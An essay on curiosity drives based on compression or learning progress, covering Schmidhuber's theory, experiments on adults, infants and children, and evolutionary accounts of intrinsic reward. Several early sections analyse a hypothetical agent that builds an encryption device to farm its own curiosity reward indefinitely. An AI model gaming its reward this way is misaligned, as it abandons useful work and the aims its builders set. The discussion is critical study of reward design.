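Herrmann and Schmidhuber define the most interesting objects as those that shorten the description of the agent's history. A random 256-bit key has no regularity of its own, but it shortens that description by nearly a million bits, so it fits their definition about as well as anything could.

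Their forecast would lead an inexperienced agent away from the device, because the stream shows no progress until the key appears. They also consider the objection that this forecast ignores what an object is about, and reply that an agent will gradually learn which kinds of objects are worth the effort. It may come to expect steady progress from mathematical proofs and little from noisy data. But the agent would also learn that streams from this device always become compressible, and this would draw it back to the device. Their reply addresses where an agent can expect progress, but not whether all progress is worth having.

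Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) don't regard artificial data as a problem in itself. An earlier version of their paper, *Position*, calls for engineers to build "scale-free synthetic environments", artificial worlds with regularities at every scale. In such a world one discovery would lead to the next, while each key from the device leads only to another key. But an agent rewarded for saved bits, with access to both, would choose whichever saved more, regardless of this difference.

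### Replies to the objection

One reply is that real agents are too limited to build and exploit such a device. This is true of today's curious robots, but computational limits also make the device rewarding, since an unlimited compressor would gain almost nothing from the key. The objection is most serious for an agent clever enough to build a cipher but not to break it.

Another reply is that building the device takes time in which the agent could learn something else. If it takes a year, the agent gives up at most the reward from that year's observations, which can't exceed their raw size. Since the device then yields a reward of nearly the raw size of everything the agent sees, the agent makes up the loss in little more than another year. The lost time is decisive only for agents with short lives, poor tools or a strong preference for early rewards.

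Belikov, who looks for a remedy in the environment, describes an agent that seeks control over its surroundings and has a notebook. The agent can earn a steady reward by writing random symbols, because an observer can tell from the notebook exactly what it did. A progress-driven agent would not be interested in random symbols, but it would be interested in symbols written in a code that it learns later.

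He proposes that actions consume energy, so that an agent running low moves unreliably and has to reach a charging point. He also suggests that other agents could disturb or compete for an easy source of reward, though he warns that they might instead divide up the toys and leave one another alone. Limited energy would force an agent watching the encrypted stream to take breaks, but after charging it would still have a strong reason to return to the device, unless running the device used more energy than the agent could collect.

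A builder can also add external reward, and Schmidhuber allows any function that combines it with the intrinsic reward, such as a simple sum. Suppose a robot gets 100 points for tidying a room and one point for each bit it saves. Ten seconds with the device would then earn it as much as tidying about 10,000 rooms. The builder would have to scale down or cap the intrinsic reward, and the right scale depends on how much the robot could earn from devices that nobody has thought of yet.

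Schmidhuber's paper also describes a stricter arrangement, in which the controller pursues compression progress only when there is no external reward or no known way to get more of it. The robot would tidy as long as tidying could bring more reward, and go to the device afterwards.

The live coverage of the talk leaves out the discussion, so it doesn't include any answer Schmidhuber may have given. He knew of the pseudorandom version by 2010, since Looks thanks both him and Rayhawk for helpful discussion. His closest published answer is his general assumption that the real world is benign enough for a curious agent. This answers the objection that the agent might be unlucky in its surroundings, but it doesn't deal with an agent that creates its own surroundings, because such an agent can build the device even in a benign world.

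### In what sense the device is a failure

The device is a great success by the standard of compression progress. Anyone who calls it a failure is relying on some other standard, for example that an agent should learn about the world, do something useful, or find what people find interesting. Looks relies on the last of these when he calls Rayhawk's sequence uninteresting to most people. The New Atlantis's blogger objected that people admire a Jackson Pollock painting, not the simple equations that may lie behind it. This objection also relies on something that isn't in the theory.

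The example is therefore evidence that the drive is target-free. Nothing in the reward distinguishes a law of nature from a key, so it contains no hidden preference for physics. The example also shows that people who recommend the drive usually want more from it than it specifies. They expect it to lead to science because science is the best available source of compression progress in the cases they have in mind.

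A drive with no specified target can still have a definite best outcome. Nobody set the device as a goal, but the formula makes it a nearly unbeatable source of reward for any agent that satisfies the assumptions. Such an agent would keep earning reward indefinitely but would make no discoveries after the second round, when it would already understand everything about the device except the next key.

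How much this damages Schmidhuber's claim depends on how one reads it. The New Atlantis's account of the talk describes only a theory of how intelligence, art and humour work, though critics have retold the exchange as if he had offered compression progress as the one goal a powerful AI would need. In his 2008 paper, he writes that the real goal of many cognitive systems is to solve problems given from outside, and he presents curiosity as a help in doing so.

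As a theory of human curiosity, progress maximisation has to explain why people wouldn't spend their lives watching the device. Part of the answer may be that a person can't decrypt a million bits in their head, so the key would be useless to them. People do enjoy detective stories, which are somewhat like a device matched to a human learner because they withhold a fact and then reveal it so that earlier scenes make sense. But few readers would want every story to have the same plot with a different murderer, which is closer to what the device offers.

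The theory has more trouble as advice for building a powerful machine. Yudkowsky argues in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) that people new to the problem of making such a machine turn out well often propose a simple design and believe it is enough. He recommends that the machine learn human values in detail. The paper appeared in a volume that Schmidhuber and Looks helped to edit. Looks's weights are a much smaller step in the same direction. Both proposals would steer the agent away from the device by adding human preferences. A builder who refuses to add any cannot object to what the agent does on the basis of the drive alone.

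## Evidence from people and the origin of the drive

Schmidhuber and Oudeyer both propose progress as an explanation of human curiosity as well as a reward for machines, so what people choose to learn is evidence for or against that explanation. If people do seek progress, such a drive can at least work in creatures that also get hungry, tired and bored. This would not show whether people have other reasons to explore, or whether a machine would get far with no other drive.

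### Four families of monsters

Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, had 382 people play an online game with four families of monsters. On each turn, the player picked a family, saw one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked, and immediately found out whether the guess was right. In the easiest family, one feature varied and determined which food a monster liked. In the next, two features varied but only one mattered, and in the third, the preferred food depended on both. In the last family, the program chose the food at random, so there was nothing to learn.

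Everyone played each family 15 times and then made 250 free choices. The researchers told 196 players that they would be tested and should learn as much as they could about all four families. The other 186 could play whatever they liked. The table gives the percentage of free choices that went to each family.

| Family | Told to learn | Free to play |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 20.6 | 33.0 |
| One relevant and one irrelevant feature | 19.3 | 21.4 |
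| Two features combined | 23.2 | 22.2 |
| Random | 36.9 | 23.4 |

The players who expected a test spent more turns on the random family than on any other, perhaps because their scores there were the lowest. Someone who cared only about progress would have dropped it after trying it for a while. Even so, 88 of these players mastered all three learnable families, compared with 52 of the players without instructions. Mastering a family meant getting 13 of 15 guesses right.

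Ten and colleagues then fitted a formula to each player's choices:

appeal of a family = a × success rate + b × progress

The success rate covers the player's last 15 turns with that family. Progress is the absolute difference between success rates in the first ten and the last nine of those turns. A third fitted number sets how closely choices follow the appeal. The researchers compared this formula with random choice and with versions that had only one of the two terms. The full formula fitted best for 71 percent of the players who expected a test and 74 percent of the others, even after a penalty for its extra fitted number.

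The full formula's advantage is reliable but small. Based on the average scores, it gave the family the player chose a probability of about 38 percent on a typical turn, compared with about 36 percent for the best simpler formula and 25 percent for random choice.

A better fit also doesn't mean that people seek progress, because b can be negative. On a scale from −1 to 1, b averaged 0.08 for the free players and 0.06 for the others, with a standard deviation of about 0.64, so many players must have avoided the families in which their scores were changing. The average a was positive in the free group and negative in the other. Two extra sentences of instruction therefore turned a mild preference for easy families into a preference for hard ones.

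The best evidence for the theory comes from comparing two groups of players. One group had a clearly positive b and an a near zero, so progress mainly guided their choices. The other group chose families where their success rate was low. Of the players guided by progress, 64 percent mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35 percent of those guided by low success. After about 80 turns, the players guided by low success increasingly chose the random family. But we can't tell from this whether following progress made people learn more. A player who is beginning to understand the third family sees her score there rise and has a good reason to stay, so her b will be positive whether or not she monitors her progress.

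The measure is noisy. A player who only guesses shows an average progress of about 0.14 by this formula, however long she plays. If her success rate instead climbed steadily from one half to one over 30 turns, her true progress would be only about 0.09. Some players with a positive b may therefore have been responding to streaks of luck.

### Infants and four-year-olds

In 2020 Francesco Poli and colleagues published an experiment on 8-month-old infants, who are too young to follow instructions or want to please an experimenter. *Individual Differences in Infants' Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* (De Boer, Poli and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment and repeats the analysis on a later sample, drawn from the original 50 infants and 40 more who did the same task.

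The infant sees a shape in the middle of a screen. The shape disappears and reappears in one of four places. In each sequence of up to 15 trials, it reappears in one particular place in 100, 80 or 60 percent of trials. An eye tracker measures how long the infant looks, and a sequence ends when the infant looks away for more than a second. On average, infants watched seven sequences and eight trials of each.

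For every trial, the researchers calculated the surprise of the event (how improbable it was), its predictability (how regular the sequence had been so far) and its information gain for an ideal learner. Before the first trial, each place has a probability of 25 percent. If the shape then appears at the top left, the learner might raise that place to 40 percent and lower the others to 20. This event has two bits of surprise but only about 0.08 bits of information gain. Late in a sequence where the shape appears in one place 60 percent of the time, an appearance elsewhere is even more surprising, at about 2.9 bits, but a learner who already knows the rule learns almost nothing from it.

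In the 2020 study, information gain predicted looking best. In the later sample, infants again looked longer when a trial offered more information (coefficient 66, standard error 21), and surprise again had no significant effect. But infants also looked longer when the sequence was less predictable (coefficient −58, standard error 20), which the 2020 study had not found. The two coefficients are too close in size to tell which matters more, even if both measures are on the same scale.

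De Boer and colleagues also tested the intelligence of 60 of the children at three and a half. In the analysis they had registered in advance, they found no significant straight-line relation between sensitivity to information and IQ. A more flexible curve explained 22 percent of the variation in IQ, almost entirely because of the third of infants who were most sensitive to information. Because the sample was small and the method changed, this result is only a hint that this kind of curiosity has lasting benefits.

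Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, analysed data from 87 children who played hide-and-seek on a touchscreen. Three characters hid behind a hedge, and the child chose one and tapped where she expected it to reappear. The characters differed in how widely their hiding places were scattered and how often they moved to a new area. The children received no reward for a correct guess and could switch characters whenever they liked.

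When a child switched, each additional unit of expected progress multiplied the odds of choosing a character by 1.42 (95 percent interval 1.02 to 1.99), and each additional unit of novelty multiplied them by 1.34 (1.16 to 1.58). The interval for progress nearly reaches 1, so its effect could be close to nothing. The size of the expected error made no significant difference.

Children whose guesses improved were less likely to leave a character while they were making progress, as the theory predicts. But children who did poorly were more likely to leave when progress was high. As a group, the children's errors didn't fall significantly over the game, which lasted about four minutes, so there was little progress to follow. The researchers did not preregister their analysis.

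A similar experiment with adults gave a clearer result. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022) report that people stayed longer in an environment when they were learning more there. When they moved on, expected progress and novelty both influenced which environment they chose next.

### Other explanations

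People often prefer things that are neither too easy nor too hard. In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) found that infants of seven and eight months were most likely to look away from events that were either very predictable or very improbable. They suggest that infants try to take in information at a medium rate. Ten and colleagues think that such preferences may result from a search for learning progress, since people often learn fastest from things of medium difficulty. To separate the two explanations, an experiment needs a task of medium difficulty that can't be learned, like the jungle wood in the Minecraft study, which an agent could find in only some of its attempts. The random family of monsters comes close to being such a task, but it also had the lowest success rate of the available options.

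Researchers don't agree on what progress is. Ten and colleagues used the absolute change in success rate, so a decline also counted as progress, while the study of four-year-olds treated a rise in errors as negative progress. In *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) use machine learning results to argue for the absolute measure, and call for new experiments to tell the interpretations apart. Until someone runs them, the studies support several related hypotheses more than a particular drive.

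*More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* reports that the effort people expect to spend doesn't affect their curiosity. This is a problem for a theory that ties curiosity to the rate of improvement, because the same gain over twice the time is half the rate. The theory may still describe how people divide their time, if being curious about something is different from choosing to work on it.

Goals and plans can also determine what people explore. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) describes a game in which players looked for the ingredients of potions. Many of them tried the first ingredient with the second, then the first with the third, and so on in the order on the screen. On average, people did this about 13 times, though the number varied widely. The language models in the study showed no such pattern. People who do this are trying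 to learn, but they choose each combination by its place on the screen, so a formula that contains only success rate and progress would not capture their plan.

*Curiosity and Metacognition* (Desvaux, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026), a review that Oudeyer co-wrote, describes four accounts of curiosity and regards them as compatible. One is based on learning, and the others treat curiosity as a way of regulating uncertainty, as a feeling about the state of one's own knowledge, and as an emotion. If the review is right, we should expect experiments to find some influence of learning progress, but such results don't show that progress is the basis of the other three.

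### What the experiments leave out

In all of these experiments, the researchers decided what there was to learn. Ten and colleagues acknowledge that their set of activities was very limited. A player could choose among four families but couldn't invent a fifth, ask why monsters have food preferences, or learn something unrelated to the game. The experiments therefore test how people choose from a task space, but provide little evidence about where people's task spaces come from.

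These studies also don't test whether the drive works across domains. In the monster game, the researchers could compare progress between families because the measure was always the share of correct guesses. A person choosing between chess and cooking by progress would need a common scale for the two, and no participant had to make such a comparison. Participants might use progress to choose among similar games but use something else, such as talent, friends or money, to decide what kind of thing to learn.

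Averages can also hide differences between people. *Autistic traits foster effective curiosity-driven exploration* warns that looking only at groups may confound the mechanisms behind exploration. The wide spread of b among the monster players also suggests that averages can mislead. Some people seem to seek progress and others seem to avoid it, and most people probably also respond to difficulty and novelty.

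### Why an agent would have the drive

Even if people seek progress, we can still ask why they should. Schmidhuber builds curiosity into a machine because it helps with external goals and saves a limited agent the work of finding out when exploring is useful. Curiosity helps most when external rewards are rare, as they are for the robot with the joystick.

Animals could also have learned to be curious because exploring led them to food. The psychologist Clark Hull thought that everything except satisfying needs such as hunger becomes rewarding in this way. But a learned reward fades if the food stops coming, whereas the chance to explore keeps its appeal. Children also start exploring very soon after birth, before they could have learned that it is useful. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) discuss Hull's theory in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* and conclude that evolution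 built in the motive because exploration helped ancestors survive. Individuals don't need to discover this benefit themselves.

### Boxes with and without food

Singh and colleagues turn this argument into a definition. They distinguish an agent's reward, which it tries to maximise, from its fitness, a score for its whole life that the agent itself may never see. For a given agent, set of environments and measure of fitness, the best reward function is

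r* = the r for which the average of F(h) is highest

Here F(h) is the fitness of a life h, and the average is over the lives the agent would lead in all the environments with r as its reward. One candidate for r is fitness itself, given in increments. The best reward function therefore does at least as well as rewarding fitness directly, and the question is whether it can do better.

To find out, they simulated an agent in a grid of 36 squares, divided by barriers into four rooms. Two of the four corners contain a box, so there are six possible arrangements. The agent can walk, open a box and eat. After it opens a box, it has one step to eat the food before the food escapes. An open box closes again with a probability of 10 percent per step. Fitness is the amount of food the agent eats in its life. In one version, closed boxes always contained food. In another, the agent lived for 20,000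 steps and the boxes were empty for the first 10,000.

The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions, each assigning numbers to combinations of hunger and the state of the boxes. In the version where the agent went hungry for the first half, the best function they found gave 0.5 for having eaten with both boxes open and 0.3 with one open. It gave a hungry agent −0.05 in most situations, but only −0.01 if a box was half open. The agent thus had a small incentive to open boxes even when they were empty. It practised this for 10,000 steps, learned where the boxes were, and was ready when food appeared. An agent whose reward depended only on whether it had eaten did worse.

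The better agent also ran back and forth between the boxes, because the walk usually took less than the ten steps a box needs on average to close. The other agent tended to wait at one box until it closed. Agents with some reward functions kept both boxes open even more of the time, but they didn't stop to eat, so their fitness was lower.

The result supports the argument that a limited agent can do better with a reward that differs from the goal it is meant to serve. The advantage depends on those limits, because an agent that already planned perfectly for its total fitness, accounting for everything it didn't know, could not improve by maximising anything else. Singh and colleagues agree with Schmidhuber on this point.

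But the experiment does not directly support learning progress. The agent got its extra reward for a half-open box, whether or not it learned anything from opening it. Learning progress was not among the 54,000 candidate rewards. The search found the right reward because every environment had boxes that sooner or later contained food. If the boxes had held poison, the same procedure would have produced an aversion to opening them.

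### What curiosity offers to evolution

Oudeyer and Smith (2016), in *How Evolution May Work Through Curiosity-Driven Developmental Process*, credit Singh and colleagues with showing that rewarding learning for its own sake can be more efficient than evolving skills for particular domains, but the experiment with the boxes doesn't show this. They also cite an argument by Andrew Barto, one of Singh's co-authors, that a motive to learn is useful when conditions, such as human culture, change faster than evolution can follow. This is plausible, since a reward for learning might still help in a world without boxes, where a reward for opening them would be useless.

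Oudeyer and Smith's own contribution is about how curiosity may influence evolution. The robot on the play mat went through stages in a fairly regular order, which an observer could mistake for an inborn timetable, although nobody had programmed them. They infer that evolution need not encode every stage, because a body, a learner and a general interest in progress can produce the stages in each generation. Evolution could then put the resulting skills to new uses, which biologists call exaptation.

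Oudeyer and Smith's main example is speech. In a simulation by Clément Moulin-Frier and colleagues, a learner with a realistic model of the human vocal tract practised whatever brought it the most progress. It learned to produce a voice, then inarticulate sounds, then something like syllables. Once it could make complex sounds, it turned to imitating others, because this now brought more progress than playing with its own voice. In other simulations, groups of learners settled on a shared set of sounds because each learner babbled and adjusted to its neighbours, but the programmers had to build in the babbling. Oudeyer and Smith suggest that curiosity could supply it, so that shared sounds could arise before language existed.

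This shows that a general drive could be enough to produce the beginnings of speech, but not that it did so in human history. The simulated learner also had a human vocal tract and imitating companions, which evolution or the programmers had to provide. Oudeyer and Smith add that curiosity must compete with other motives. They expect caution to outweigh curiosity where competition for survival is fierce, and they note that human children are protected for an unusually long time. They leave open how the motives interact.

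### From usefulness to purpose

An agent can have a useful drive without pursuing the benefit that makes it useful. The designers of the agent with the boxes chose its reward because it led to more food in the end. But even if the food never arrives, a hungry agent loses less reward by opening a box than by doing anything else, so it will go on opening empty boxes for the rest of its life. The reward is not defined in terms of future food, and the agent doesn't need to know why its designers chose it.

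Similarly, Singh and colleagues mention that animals with no unmet need will work hard for electrical stimulation of the brain. Evolution presumably kept the reward system because it usually led animals to things they needed, but animals still work for the stimulation when an experimenter triggers that system directly.

We can infer a little from the fact that a drive was selected for its usefulness. It worked on average for that kind of agent in the environments where it was selected, and its strength probably suited those environments. An evolved curiosity that made animals ignore predators would have disappeared, so we should expect human curiosity to come with other motives that keep it in check. If the environments change, the drive may persist after it has stopped being useful.

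The encrypted stream from Schmidhuber's discussion with Yudkowsky is such a change. Suppose a builder tries many rewards and keeps compression progress because robots that use it solve more household tasks. If no test house contains an encryption device, the tests don't show what a robot would do with one. A robot clever enough to build the device would still get its reward from it, and past success on household tasks would give it no reason to stop. If the test houses did contain such devices, the builder would probably choose a different reward or limit this one.

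Schmidhuber's argument for building in curiosity therefore gives the builder good reason to expect that a curious agent will do better at external tasks when they come up, provided that what it has learned is relevant to them. Whether the agent then turns to those tasks depends on how the builder weighs external reward against progress.
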